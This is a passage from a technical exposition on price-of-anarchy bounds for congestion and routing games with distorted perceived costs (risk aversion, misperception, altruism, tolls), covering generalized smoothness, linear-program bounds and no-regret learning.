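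Suppose expected delays are smooth in the ordinary sense, with constants (1, μ). The left side of the biased condition is then c(x)x′ + γv(x)(x′ − x), and there are two cases, depending on the sign of the second term.

1. **The road should carry less traffic.** Here x′ − x is negative, so aversion to the road's variance helps. Dropping the term leaves c(x)x′, and ordinary smoothness bounds it by c(x′)x′ + μc(x)x.
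2. **The road should carry more traffic.** The left side is now at most (1+γτ)c(x)x′. Costs never fall as the load grows, so this is at most (1+γτ)c(x′)x′.

The constants (1+γτ, μ) cover both cases, so the bound is (1+γτ)/(1−μ), which equals 1.6 for affine costs and γτ = 0.2. Meir and Parkes derived this bound first. The shorter argument by cases follows *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing*, whose proof requires smoothness and the cap on variance only at the equilibrium loads.

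That paper also shows how close real losses can come to the bound. Its smallest example uses the Braess network again, but the link from a to b always takes one hour. The roads s–b and a–t also average an hour, but their variance is at the cap. The roads s–a and b–t have no delay until half the traffic uses them. Their delay then rises linearly to γτ hours when all the traffic uses them.

Drivers who ignore risk can split evenly over the two outer routes and need one hour each, which is optimal. Risk-averse drivers all take the link because it is predictable, so both of the other roads on their route fill up and each driver needs 1 + 2γτ hours. None of them would prefer an outer route. These roads have μ = 1/2, so the bound is 2 + 2γτ, one more than the true ratio, a difference that hardly matters when risk aversion is strong. The paper obtains the same kind of result for values of μ closer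 to 1 by nesting copies of this network inside one another.

### Kleer and Schäfer's bound for one-sided error

Suppose an analyst knows only that the perceived cost of every road lies between c and (1+δ)c. Risk aversion has this form with δ = γτ, so the argument by cases gives constants (1+δ, μ) and, for affine costs, a bound of 4(1+δ)/3.

This argument wastes something. The second case forces λ up to 1+δ but doesn't use μ at all. The first case needs μ but was settled with λ = 1, although a larger λ was already available. Kleer and Schäfer use the larger λ there too and recompute μ as the smallest number for which

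c(x)x′ ≤ (1+δ)c(x′)x′ + μc(x)x.

For c(x) = ax, the difference xx′ − (1+δ)x′² is largest at x′ = x/(2(1+δ)), where it equals x²/(4(1+δ)). A fixed cost does not raise this requirement, so μ = 1/(4(1+δ)) works for all affine costs and the bound becomes

(1+δ)² / (3/4 + δ).

The improvement over the older bound increases with δ. At δ = 0.2 the new bound is 1.52, compared with 1.6 before, and at δ = 1 it is 2.29, compared with 2.67. For large δ the new bound is close to δ + 5/4, while the older bound grows a third faster.

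Kleer and Schäfer prove that their bound is tight for any class of costs that contains all fixed costs and allows costs to be scaled up or down. An example with affine costs has two roads. The first has a fixed cost of 1 but is perceived to cost 1+δ, and the second costs (1+δ)x and is perceived correctly. If all the traffic uses the second road, both seem to cost 1+δ, so nobody has a reason to switch. Risk aversion can produce these perceived costs if the first road is risky and the second is not. The mean-variance bound can therefore always be replaced by Kleer and Schäfer's, with δ = γτ, and for affine costs no better bound exists.

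Recomputing μ does not help with every type of road. In the Braess example, the roads s–a and b–t have zero cost at half their equilibrium load. Multiplying that cost by 1+δ still gives zero, so μ stays at 1/2.

### Errors of 10 per cent in either direction

Suppose now that drivers can also underestimate costs. Let the perceived cost be at most A times and at least 1/B of the true cost. On roads that should carry more traffic, overestimation requires λ = A, as before. On roads that should carry less, underestimation does the harm, and the left side of the condition is at most

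(1 − 1/B)c(x)x + c(x)x′/B.

Applying ordinary smoothness with (1, μ₀) to the last term gives μ = 1 − (1−μ₀)/B. The bound is then AB/(1−μ₀), which is the ordinary bound 1/(1−μ₀) multiplied by the error factors A and B.

If drivers misjudge every road by up to 10 per cent, A is 1.1 and B is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With affine costs, the bound is 1.1 × 1.11 × 4/3, or about 1.63.

Kleer and Schäfer's one-sided bound applies to the same drivers once we divide all perceived costs by 0.9. No driver changes route, but perceived costs now lie between 1 and 1.1/0.9 = 1.222 times the true ones, so δ = 0.222 and the one-sided formula gives 1.54. The whole improvement comes from recomputing μ, since rescaling alone still gives 1.222 × 4/3 = 1.63.

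A network of two roads reaches a ratio of 1.54 between the average travel time at equilibrium and at the optimum. The first road always takes 36 minutes. The second takes 44 minutes if everybody uses it, and proportionally less with less traffic. Drivers overestimate the first road's time by 10 per cent and underestimate the second's by 10 per cent, so both seem to take 39.6 minutes when everybody uses the second. Nobody then has a reason to switch, and everyone spends 44 minutes. The optimum sends 41 per cent of drivers along the second road, which then takes 18 minutes, and the rest along the first, for an average of 28.6 minutes.

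Drivers who knew the true times would need 36 minutes each, so in this example selfishness and misjudgment each account for roughly half of the loss. If the two errors were reversed, the average would be only 31.6 minutes, less than with correct perception. An analyst who knows only the 10 per cent figure cannot tell which of these cases applies, so the bound has to cover the worse one.

With steeper costs, the same error leads to larger ratios. For polynomials of degree four and errors of 10 per cent, recomputing μ gives a bound of 2.49, while multiplying the ordinary bound by both factors gives 2.63.

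### The constants for affine costs

Meir and Parkes collected most of these constants. The last row comes from Kleer and Schäfer. Every row assumes a uniform population and a continuum of players.

| Distortion | Perceived cost of a road | λ | μ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | c(x) | 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 |
| Pessimism, p from 1 to 2 | c(px) | 1 | (2−p)²/4 | 4/(4p−p²) |
| Pessimism, p above 2 | c(px) | p²/(4p−4) | 0 | p²/(4p−4) |
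| Altruism or tolls, β from 0 to 1 | c(x) + βxc′(x) | 1 | (1−β)²/4 | 4/((3−β)(1+β)) |
| Altruism or tolls, β above 1 | c(x) + βxc′(x) | (1+β)²/(4β) | 0 | (1+β)²/(4β) |
| Aversion to variance | c(x) + γv(x), with v ≤ τc | 1+γτ | 1/4 | 4(1+γτ)/3 |
| Error in both directions | between c/B and Ac | A | 1 − 3/(4B) | 4AB/3 |
| One-sided error | between c and (1+δ)c | 1+δ | 1/(4(1+δ)) | (1+δ)²/(3/4+δ) |

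### Distortions that belong to whole routes

Many commuters want a buffer large enough to get them there on time nineteen days out of twenty. Nikolova and Stier-Moses note that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation fits this way of thinking about risk, because it can be read as a quantile of the delay. But standard deviations do not add up along a route, although the variances of independent delays do. If two roads have independent delays with standard deviations of 3 and 4 minutes, the route has a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

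This can reverse a driver's preference. Suppose he minimizes the mean plus one standard deviation. He prefers a road that always takes 12 minutes to one that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, which seems to him to take 13. Now suppose both roads lead to the same bridge, whose delay has a standard deviation of 4. Excluding the bridge's average delay, which is the same for both routes, the route with the certain road comes to 12 + 4 = 16 and the route with the risky one to 10 + 5 = 15, so he switches to the risky road. No fixed perceived cost for each road could produce both choices, because the shared bridge would add the same amount to both routes.

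Kleer and Schäfer handle such cases by limiting the distortion of the whole route. They assume that a route's perceived cost is between 1 and 1+δ times its true cost. If every road's standard deviation is at most κ times its mean, the same is true of every route, so a driver who adds γ times the standard deviation to the mean satisfies the assumption with δ = γκ.

Their proof compares total bills at frozen equilibrium costs. The true bill C(x) is at most the perceived bill, which is at most the perceived bill for any other arrangement x′. That in turn is at most 1+δ times the true bill for x′ at the frozen costs. Ordinary smoothness with constants (1, μ) now gives C(x) ≤ (1+δ)[C(x′) + μC(x)], and therefore a bound of

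(1+δ) / (1 − (1+δ)μ),

provided that (1+δ)μ is less than 1. For affine costs this is 4(1+δ)/(3−δ), or 1.71 at δ = 0.2, where the bound for roads is 1.52. The formula breaks down at δ = 3, but only because λ is fixed at 1. Setting λ = (1+δ)/2 instead gives affine costs a bound of (1+δ)², which is the better one for every δ above 1.

The bound for routes is weaker because it covers more kinds of behaviour. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Path Deviations Outperform Approximate Stability in Heterogeneous Congestion Games*, compared distorted routes with approximate equilibria, in which no driver's route costs more than 1+δ times the lowest-cost alternative. For a uniform population with one origin and one destination, the two sets of outcomes are identical. Any approximate equilibrium can be reproduced by distorting perceived route costs. If M is the cost of the most expensive route in use, we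 can raise the perceived cost of every lower-cost route to M. This increases no route's cost by more than a factor of 1+δ, and no driver then sees a better option. So a bound for distorted routes must also hold for drivers who perceive every cost correctly but do not switch for a small gain.

The same paper covers matroid congestion games, in which each player might choose, for example, a set of links that joins all the nodes of a network without forming a loop. If a uniform distortion acts on each link separately, the distorted equilibrium costs at most 1+δ times as much as the undistorted one, but the ratio can be unbounded if the distortion can act on whole sets of links.

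### Choosing between the bounds

Several of these bounds can apply to the same drivers and still give very different numbers. For drivers on affine roads with a pessimism factor of 1.5, four of them are valid:

| What the analyst assumes | Bound |
|---|---|
| Perceived cost is exactly c(1.5x) | 1.07 |
| Each road's perceived cost is between c and 1.5c, with μ recomputed | 1.80 |
| The same range, with μ left at 1/4 | 2.00 |
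| Each route's perceived cost is between 1 and 1.5 times its true cost | 2.40 |

The third bound is loose because of how it is proved, and there is never a reason to prefer it to the second. The first two are both tight, but under different assumptions. In the worst case for the second, drivers exaggerate a fixed cost by half and see congestion correctly, which is the opposite of what pessimists do. Knowing the form of a distortion can therefore matter far more than knowing its size.

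Assuming a form for the distortion is risky because the form may be wrong. If drivers perceive double the actual load, the first line of reasoning implies that they reach the optimum. But if they instead double every cost, including the fixed ones, they drive exactly as undistorted drivers would, and the ratio can be 4/3.

An analyst with partial knowledge of the biases can use the separate inequalities for the fixed and variable parts of the cost. Suppose surveys show that drivers exaggerate the congestion part of each road's cost by a factor between 1.5 and 2.5, and judge the fixed part to within 10 per cent. The fixed part requires λ ≥ 1.1 and μ ≥ 0.1. With λ = 1.1, the variable part requires only μ ≥ 0.01, so the constants (1.1, 0.1) satisfy both inequalities and give a bound of 1.22. If the analyst used only the overall range of perceived costs, from 0.9 to 2.5 times the true costs,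 the one-sided formula would give a bound of 3.05.

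## Bounds for finitely many players and for players who learn

In a game with finitely many players, a road with x users costs a player ĉ(x) if he is already on it, but ĉ(x+1) if he moves to it. The road-by-road condition for a continuum of drivers ignores this difference, so finite games need a condition that follows individual players. An outcome a lists one action a_i for each player i, and (a′_i, a_−i) is the outcome in which player i alone has switched to a′_i. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, call a game generalized smooth, with constants λ > 0 and μ < 1, if for all outcomes a and a′

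Σ Ĉ_i(a′_i, a_−i) − Σ Ĉ_i(a) + C(a) ≤ λC(a′) + μC(a).

The two sums give the total perceived change when each player in turn tries his part of a′ while the others stay where they are.

The proof takes one line. In a pure Nash equilibrium of the perceived game, no player can lower his perceived cost by switching alone, so every difference Ĉ_i(a′_i, a_−i) − Ĉ_i(a) is at least zero. Therefore

C(a) ≤ C(a) + Σ [Ĉ_i(a′_i, a_−i) − Ĉ_i(a)] ≤ λC(a′) + μC(a),

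and with a′ as the true optimum the biased price of anarchy is at most λ/(1−μ).

Each player has his own perceived cost in this proof, so it also covers players with different distortions, for whom the argument about loads failed. But the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of players unless the game has more structure.

### Random and learned play

A distorted game may have no pure equilibrium. Congestion games with altruistic players and affine costs always have one, according to Chen and colleagues, but those with steeper costs may not. If a game has none, a bound that holds only for pure equilibria doesn't apply to any of its outcomes.

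Every finite game has a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over outcomes from which no player gains on average by committing in advance to a fixed action. Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six resources, numbered 0 to 5, each of which costs its number of users. In a pure equilibrium, every player has a resource to himself and pays 1. Suppose instead that a mediator picks the set {0, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 5} at random, then randomly assigns two players to one resource in that set and one player to each of the others. Each player pays 3/2 on average. If a player commits to a fixed resource beforehand, the expected number of other players there is 1/2, so he still pays 3/2 on average, and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player who hears his assignment before choosing could do better, because if he is assigned to resource 2, for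 example, he knows that resource 3 is empty and that he would pay only 1 there.

The same proof works once we take expectations. When a is drawn from the distribution, each player's expected perceived cost is at most what he would expect from always playing a′_i, so the expected sum of the differences is at least zero. The condition holds for every outcome, so it also holds on average, which gives E[C(a)] ≤ λC(a′) + μE[C(a)].

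Players who learn by repetition satisfy nearly the same inequality. Suppose they play outcomes a¹, …, a^T, and let r_i be player i's average regret, meaning his average perceived cost minus what the best fixed action would have cost him against the same play by the others. Write a* for the true optimum. Applied to round t, the condition gives

(1−μ)C(a^t) ≤ λC(a*) + Σ [Ĉ_i(a^t) − Ĉ_i(a*_i, a^t_−i)].

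Average this over all rounds. The action a*_i is one of the fixed actions with which regret compares player i, so his bracket averages at most r_i, and

average true cost ≤ [λC(a*) + Σ r_i] / (1−μ).

In no-regret play every r_i falls to zero or below as T grows, and the bound approaches λ/(1−μ) times the optimum.

The regret here is in perceived cost, while the bound concerns true cost. A commuter who believes that a 30-minute road takes 40 minutes has no perceived regret about using a 35-minute road every day. He actually loses five minutes each morning, and learning from his own perceptions won't correct that, but the theorem holds anyway. If regret in true cost vanished instead, the distortion would no longer matter and the ordinary smoothness bound would apply. The unit of perceived cost doesn't matter, because rescaling it changes the regrets, λ and 1−μ by the same factor.

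The proof by Chen and colleagues for altruists shows how the two kinds of cost separate. Player i perceives (1−β_i)C_i + β_iC, so his equilibrium condition has the social cost on both sides. Let C_−i = C − C_i be the cost to everyone else. Moving the altruistic part of his current cost to the right leaves

E[C_i(a)] ≤ E[C_i(a′_i, a_−i) + β_i(C_−i(a′_i, a_−i) − C_−i(a))].

Only the player's own true cost remains on the left, and summing over the players gives the true social cost. The right side is the expected left side of their smoothness condition for altruists, so it is at most λC(a′) + μE[C(a)]. For no-regret play, they do the same in each round, with regret defined by the altruistic cost. When the players' true costs add up to C, their condition is generalized smoothness with altruistic perceived costs.

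Whether regret vanishes depends on how the players adapt. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, study standard learning rules in games with a continuum of drivers and polynomial costs of degree p. If the drivers react too strongly to each day's delays, the traffic never settles, and its average cost can be 2^p times the optimum. Such a factor can arise with just two identical roads of cost x^p. If all the traffic alternates between them, everyone's cost is 1 each day instead of the (1/2)^p they would have if they split evenly, which is 16 times as much when p = 4. A driver who stayed on either road would have had a cost of 1 only every second day, so his average regret remains at 1/2 and the theorem doesn't cover such play. To guarantee convergence, learners have to scale down their reactions to suit the largest possible delays,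 which makes them slow to respond.

### Where ordinary smoothness falls short

Roughgarden's inequality for finite games has only Σ Ĉ_i(a′_i, a_−i) on its left side. It agrees with the generalized version when the perceived costs add up to the social cost. If they add up to less in even one outcome, his theorem does not apply, so it does not cover most subsidies. If they always add up to more, the theorem applies but its bound is never exact.

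Chandan and colleagues prove the last point in a few steps. Suppose that the perceived costs always add up to at least γC(a), with γ > 1. At an equilibrium,

γC(a) ≤ Σ Ĉ_i(a) ≤ Σ Ĉ_i(a′_i, a_−i) ≤ λC(a′) + μC(a).

The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(γ−μ), which is smaller than λ/(1−μ) for every choice of constants. The ordinary argument gives the larger bound because it replaces γ with 1.

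Ordinary smoothness can give a much looser bound than generalized smoothness. For example, doubling every perceived cost in affine congestion games, whose usual constants are (5/3, 1/3), leaves the worst ratio at 5/2. Ordinary smoothness then holds with constants (10/3, 2/3), which give a bound of 10, and the best available constants lower it only to 7.33. Generalized smoothness holds with constants (10/3, −1/3), which still give 5/2.

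Bounds that are loose in this way can also mislead a designer. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) consider agents who choose which targets to cover. Each covered target adds its value to welfare once, however many agents choose it, and the designer decides what payoff each agent pursues. An obvious rule splits a target's value equally among the agents on it, so that payoffs add up to the welfare. Its worst equilibrium achieves half of the optimal welfare. Another rule gives a lone agent the full value, but gives each of two agents 0.418 of it and each of three 0.254. These payoffs add up to less than the welfare, and the worst equilibrium achieves 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the optimum. Ordinary smoothness cannot prove a guarantee above 50 per cent for any rule, so a designer who relied on it would have no reason to prefer the second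 rule.

### Computing the exact bound with a linear program

In congestion games the condition again splits up by resource. Take one resource with x users in the equilibrium and y in the optimum, z of whom use it in both. If everyone tries his optimal action in turn, the z players who stay see no change in load, and each of the y − z newcomers sees the load rise to x + 1. The resource therefore has to satisfy

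(y−z)ĉ(x+1) + zĉ(x) − xĉ(x) + c(x)x ≤ λc(y)y + μc(x)x.

This is linear in λ and μ, but the quantity to minimize, λ/(1−μ), is not. Chandan and colleagues therefore divide by λ and use the variables ν = 1/λ and ρ = (1−μ)/λ. The task is now to make ρ as large as possible, subject to

c(y)y − ρc(x)x + ν[(x−z)ĉ(x) − (y−z)ĉ(x+1)] ≥ 0

for every type of resource and every possible (x, y, z), and the bound is 1/ρ. There are only two unknowns, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of players. How many routes each player can choose from makes no difference.

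With two players and affine costs, every resource is a combination of one whose cost equals its number of users and one with a fixed cost of 1. Without distortion, the constraints are as follows.

| x | y | z | Cost equal to number of users | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ν ≤ 1 | ν ≤ 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | ν ≤ 2 | ν ≤ 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ρ ≤ ν | ρ ≤ ν |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | ρ ≤ ν | ρ ≤ ν |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ρ ≤ 1 − ν | ρ ≤ 1 |
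| 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ ≤ 1 | ρ ≤ 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | ρ ≤ 4 − 2ν | ρ ≤ 2 − ν |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | ρ ≤ (1 + 2ν)/4 | ρ ≤ (1 + ν)/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | ρ ≤ 1 | ρ ≤ 1 |

The limits ν and 1 − ν are equal at ν = 1/2, so the largest possible ρ is 1/2. This corresponds to λ = 2 and μ = 0, and the price of anarchy for two players is 2. An earlier linear program by Bilò gives a weaker bound of 2.5. It has no variable z, so it allows a player to join a resource that already has two users, although the game has no third player.

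We can also build a worst-case game from the constraints that hold with equality. The row (1, 0, 0) corresponds to roads that one player uses in the equilibrium and nobody uses in the optimum, and the row (1, 1, 0) to roads that one player uses in the equilibrium and the other uses in the optimum. Four roads are enough, each with a cost equal to its number of users. Player 1 can take roads 1 and 3, or road 4 alone. Player 2 can take roads 2 and 4, or road 3 alone. If both take two roads, each has a cost of 2. Player 1 would still have a cost of 2 if he moved to road 4, because he would share it with player 2, so this is an equilibrium with a total cost of 4. If both take their single road, each has a cost of 1 and the total is 2.

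For more players, the construction uses two rings of resources on which every player occupies the same pattern, shifted one place from the previous player's. All players are then in the same position, so if their equilibrium conditions hold in total, each holds separately. Adding up the conditions therefore does not weaken the bound, which is exact for the whole class of games. The bound is also no larger for coarse correlated equilibria than for pure ones.

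To add a distortion, we change ĉ and keep c the same. Suppose the two players judge congestion correctly but see every fixed cost as h times its true size. Then hν replaces ν in the last column of the table. For h between 1 and 2 the solution doesn't change, so even seeing the fixed costs as twice their true size does no harm in the worst case. Above 2 the price of anarchy equals h. Below 1 it is 1 + 1/h, so players who see only half of each fixed cost can end up with three times the optimal cost. In the four-road example, let roads 1 and 2 have a fixed cost of 2, which the players see as 1. They choose as before, but each player's cost in the equilibrium is now 3, when it could be 1.

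Different types of road have to go into the program together. In a three-player example from Chandan and colleagues, the price of anarchy is 2.5 if every road's cost is proportional to its load and players perceive it correctly. It is 2 if every road has a fixed cost but players believe that the cost rises in proportion to the load. A network with both types can reach 2.6, so computing a bound for each type separately and keeping the larger one would give a bound that is too low. The correctly perceived roads allow 2.5 only at ν = 0.6, where the misperceived roads allow no bound below 5. The best compromise is ν = 7/13.

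We can also use the same program to choose the distortion. The perceived cost ĉ appears only in a product with ν, so we can treat that product as the unknown and solve for the perceived cost that gives the smallest bound. With these optimal perceived costs, we can handle each type separately, and the bound for a mixed network is the largest of the bounds for its types.

These results assume that the players share the same ĉ on each resource and that the network can have any shape. The bound may be too high for a narrower class of networks. On parallel roads with affine costs, where all players have the same options, the worst pure equilibrium has 4/3 of the optimal cost. Roughgarden notes that no smoothness argument can prove this, because it would also apply to randomized equilibria, some of which are worse.

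Learning players may also avoid the worst case. In the game with four roads, each player is indifferent at the bad equilibrium. If player 2 moves to road 3 even occasionally, player 1 does better on road 4, and both move towards the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues prove more generally that the equilibria that make these bounds tight in congestion games are unstable under natural learning rules. The bound is still correct, but learners are unlikely to stay at the equilibrium that attains it.

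An affine cost that an analyst fits to data can be positive at every load that occurs and still have a negative constant term. With such costs, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. In the same game, let roads 3 and 4 cost 0.01 with one user and 1.01 with two. Each player's cost is then 1.01 in the bad equilibrium and 0.01 at the optimum, so the ratio is 101. The usual constants (5/3, 1/3) require both coefficients to be nonnegative.

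### Rescaling one player's costs

Here too, multiplying all perceived costs by a common factor does not affect the bound, and neither does adding a constant to one player's perceived costs. Rescaling one player's perceived costs alone also leaves his choices unchanged, but it can spoil the bound.

Suppose driver 1 has a short road that costs him 1 and a detour that costs him 2. Driver 2's usual road costs her 3 if he takes the short road and 1 if he takes the detour. She also has a slow road that always costs 20. He takes the short road, she takes her usual one, and the total is 4. In the optimum, he takes the detour and the total is 3, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

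The condition compares each outcome with the optimum. At the equilibrium, his switch to the detour adds 1 and she does not switch, so the left side of the condition is 4 + 1 = 5. If she is on the slow road instead, the true total is 21, his switch adds 1 and hers saves 17, so the left side is 21 + 1 − 17 = 5. The best constants are (5/3, 0), which give a bound of 5/3.

If driver 1 counts every minute as ten, he still takes the short road. But his switch to the detour now adds 10 instead of 1, so both left sides rise to 14 and the best possible bound becomes 14/3.

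Nadav and Roughgarden explain why this can happen in *The Limits of Smoothness*. A smoothness bound covers every distribution over outcomes for which the players' total regret about not playing their optimal actions is at most zero. One player's losses may therefore cancel another's gains. Driver 1 perceives a gain of 10 from avoiding the detour, which can offset an average loss of 10 for driver 2. Driver 2 loses that much if she takes the slow road with probability 10/17, and the expected true total is then 14. She would never choose to do so, but a condition on total regret cannot exclude it.

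The remedy is to give each player a weight w_i ≥ 0:

Σ w_i[Ĉ_i(a′_i, a_−i) − Ĉ_i(a)] + C(a) ≤ λC(a′) + μC(a).

The proof still works with these weights because each bracket is at least zero on its own at an equilibrium. For learning players, w_ir_i replaces r_i. A weight of 1/10 for driver 1 cancels the rescaling and restores the bound of 5/3. A weight of zero improves it to 4/3, the exact ratio, so player weights can improve a bound even without any rescaling. Nadav and Roughgarden obtain the weights from a linear program with one variable per player. In their example with two jobs of different sizes on two machines, the bound falls from 16/9 (about 1.78) to 49/30 (about 1.63). Weights don't improve the bound in symmetric games, where all players have the same options and cost functions.

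The weights repair the inequality only because true costs stay fixed. If an analyst measures welfare by adding up the players' own payoffs, rescaling one player's payoffs changes welfare too. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. They argue that payoffs often have no common unit, so neither ratio is more correct. They instead measure welfare by a product of payoffs, each raised to a fixed power, so that the scale factors cancel when one product is divided by another. In their example, that ratio is 9/4 on either scale. They also replace the sums in the smoothness condition with products. An analyst who can measure true costs in minutes or money does not need the product measure of welfare.

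Piliouras and colleagues point out that rescaling each player's costs by a separate factor preserves the equilibria but can change the path that learning takes. With a fixed rule for adjusting to costs, a player who counts every minute as ten reacts ten times as strongly. The weighted bound applies to him as long as his average regret still falls to zero.

### When only the size of the error is known

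The results so far require the analyst to know how Ĉ_i differs from C_i. An analyst who knows only how large the difference can be can use the ordinary smoothness constants of the true game and treat the players as responding imperfectly to true costs.

Suppose every perceived cost is within 10 per cent of the true one. A player who prefers his current action sees it as no more expensive than the alternative. Its true cost is then at most 1.1/0.9 = 1.222 times that of the alternative. In general, if no player's current cost exceeds q times what he would pay after switching, then

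C(a) ≤ q Σ C_i(a′_i, a_−i) ≤ q[λC(a′) + μC(a)],

and the ratio is at most qλ/(1−qμ). Roughgarden proved this bound for approximate equilibria, including approximate coarse correlated ones.

For affine congestion games, the formula with constants (5/3, 1/3) becomes 5q/(3−q). An error of 10 per cent in either direction raises the bound from 2.5 to 3.44. At q = 3 the denominator is zero and the formula gives no bound.

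That failure comes from the choice of constants. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, show that affine games also have the constants

λ = (z² + 3z + 1)/(2z + 1) and μ = 1/(2z + 1)

for every positive whole number z. Setting z = 1 gives the usual pair. Larger values of z have a smaller μ, so they tolerate a larger q. The best choice is the largest z for which z²/(z+1) is at most q, and the resulting bound is tight for approximate equilibria.

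| Largest error in perceived cost | q | Bound with (5/3, 1/3) | Bound with the best constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5% either way | 1.105 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| 10% either way | 1.222 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 20% either way | 1.5 | 5.00 | 4.71 |
| 50% either way | 3 | none | 14.25 |

With a continuum of drivers, an approximate equilibrium can include behaviour that no shared misperception of roads would produce. The same could in principle happen with finitely many players, but at 10 per cent this makes no difference. In an example that follows the construction by Christodoulou and colleagues, three players each have a main road, which takes 13 minutes per user, and a side road, which takes 3 minutes per user. If everyone keeps to his own two roads, each needs 16 minutes. Suppose instead that each player uses the main roads of both others and the side road of one of them, with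 two users on every main road and one on every side road. Each then needs 26 + 26 + 3 = 55 minutes. A player who returned to his own roads would be the third user of the main road and the second user of the side road, and would need 39 + 6 = 45 minutes.

He will stay where he is if he underestimates the present costs by 10 per cent and overestimates the costs with one more user by 10 per cent, since both options then seem to take 49.5 minutes. All three players can make these errors, and the ratio is then 55/16, or about 3.44. This can happen in finite games because a road's present cost and its cost to a newcomer are costs at different loads, so a player can underestimate one and overestimate the other.

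An error can also have a fixed size. Suppose each player's perceived cost is always within ε minutes of the true one. His current action then costs him at most 2ε more than any alternative, since he may underestimate one by ε and overestimate the other by ε. Summing over n players gives C(a) ≤ λC(a′) + μC(a) + 2nε, and hence

C(a) ≤ (λ · optimum + 2nε) / (1−μ).

This bound exists for every ε. With the constants (5/3, 1/3), it equals 2.5 times the optimum plus 3ε per player. If the optimal trip averages 20 minutes and errors are at most two minutes, the ratio is at most 2.8. If the optimal trip averages only two minutes, the same errors raise the bound on the ratio to 5.5. Christodoulou and colleagues prefer relative errors for this reason. Players' costs can differ widely, so the same ε may be trivial for some and enormous for others, and bounding a ratio calls for a definition of error that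 doesn't depend on scale.

The additive bound can be sharper than it looks, because only errors in comparisons matter. If a player overestimates all his options by the same amount, his choices don't change, and the analyst can subtract that amount before measuring ε. In repeated play, the error only has to be small on average over the outcomes that occur and over the hypothetical switches to the optimal actions. A player may never take some of those optimal actions, so it isn't enough for him to perceive accurately the ones he does take. Any remaining regret adds to 2nε in the numerator.

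An analyst who understands part of the distortion can put that part into Ĉ_i, find the generalized constants, and let ε cover only the gap between this model and what the players really perceive. The additive formula then holds with the new constants. For example, if the analyst knows that the players pay a certain toll but may misjudge their travel time by a minute, the toll goes into Ĉ_i and ε is one minute.

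## How altruism, spite and misjudged load change the bound in finite games

In finite games too, knowing the form of a distortion gives a much better bound than knowing only its size. In an affine congestion game, a full altruist's cost is never more than twice what it would be if he switched strategies. The bound for approximate equilibria therefore applies with q = 2 and gives 7.33, whereas the true worst ratio for full altruists is 3.

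Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, obtain such figures from a model with a single number ρ, the weight a player gives to each other user of a resource. (It has nothing to do with the ρ of the linear program.) He counts himself in full, so a road with x users and true cost ax + b seems to him to cost

a[1 + ρ(x−1)] + b.

All players share the same ρ, and undistorted players have ρ = 1.

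### One number for several distortions

The simplest interpretation of ρ is the factor by which a player misjudges the load from others. A player who overestimates the number of other users by 20 per cent has ρ = 1.2.

Altruism has the same effect. On a road of cost ax, a player adds a to the cost of each of the x−1 others. If he gives their costs the weight β, his perceived cost is ax + βa(x−1), which equals a[1 + (1+β)(x−1)]. Hence ρ = 1 + β, and a full altruist (β = 1) counts every other user twice. For a spiteful player, β is negative and ρ is below 1, because the delay he causes others partly offsets the delay they cause him.

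A toll that doesn't vary with traffic also lowers ρ. Suppose the toll on each road is a fraction k of a lone user's cost, or k(a+b). The cost including the toll is then (1+k)(a+b) + a(x−1). Dividing every cost by 1+k doesn't change any player's choice and gives a[1 + (x−1)/(1+k)] + b, so ρ = 1/(1+k).

Kleer and Schäfer also cover a model by Nikolova, Piliouras and Shamma in which each road serves its users in random order and a user waits only for those ahead of him. A risk-neutral player expects half of the others to be ahead, so ρ = 1/2. A pessimist, who assumes he always comes last, has ρ = 1. The true cost also changes, because the x users of a road wait a(1 + 2 + … + x) in total, which gives each other user a weight of one half. The worst ratio is 5/3 for risk-neutral players and 2 for pessimists.

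### An inequality in two whole numbers

In their proof for ordinary affine costs, Chen and colleagues first show that we can assume every road's cost equals its number of users. A road of cost 3x can become three roads in a row, each of cost x. A fixed cost can become a set of private roads, one for each player. Neither change affects the players' costs or choices.

Now let x be a road's number of users in the equilibrium and y its number in the optimum. A player who switches to the road sees a load of at most 1 + ρx, so generalized smoothness holds if

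y(1+ρx) − x[1+ρ(x−1)] + x² ≤ λy² + μx²

for all non-negative whole numbers x and y. Take λ = (4ρ+1)/3 and μ = (2−ρ)/3. Multiplying by 3 and collecting terms turns the inequality into

ρ(4y² + 2x² − 3xy − 3x) + (y−x)(x+y−3) ≥ 0.

When x = 1 and y = 0, this requires ρ to be at most 2. When y = 1 and x is 1 or 2, both terms are zero whatever ρ is. For every other road in use, the first bracket is positive, so a larger ρ makes the condition easier to meet. The strictest of these cases have large x and y, with x about 3.73 times y, and require ρ to be at least 0.626.

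The restriction to whole numbers matters because the inequality fails for undistorted players at x = 1.5 and y = 1. That case cannot arise, since x is the number of users on a road.

For ρ between 0.626 and 2, the worst ratio is therefore at most

(4ρ+1)/(1+ρ) = (5+4β)/(2+β).

The worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for full altruists. Caragiannis and colleagues first proved this bound for pure equilibria, and Chen and colleagues observed that the argument also covers coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret play. When players care more about others than about themselves (β above 1), the worst ratio is 2 + β.

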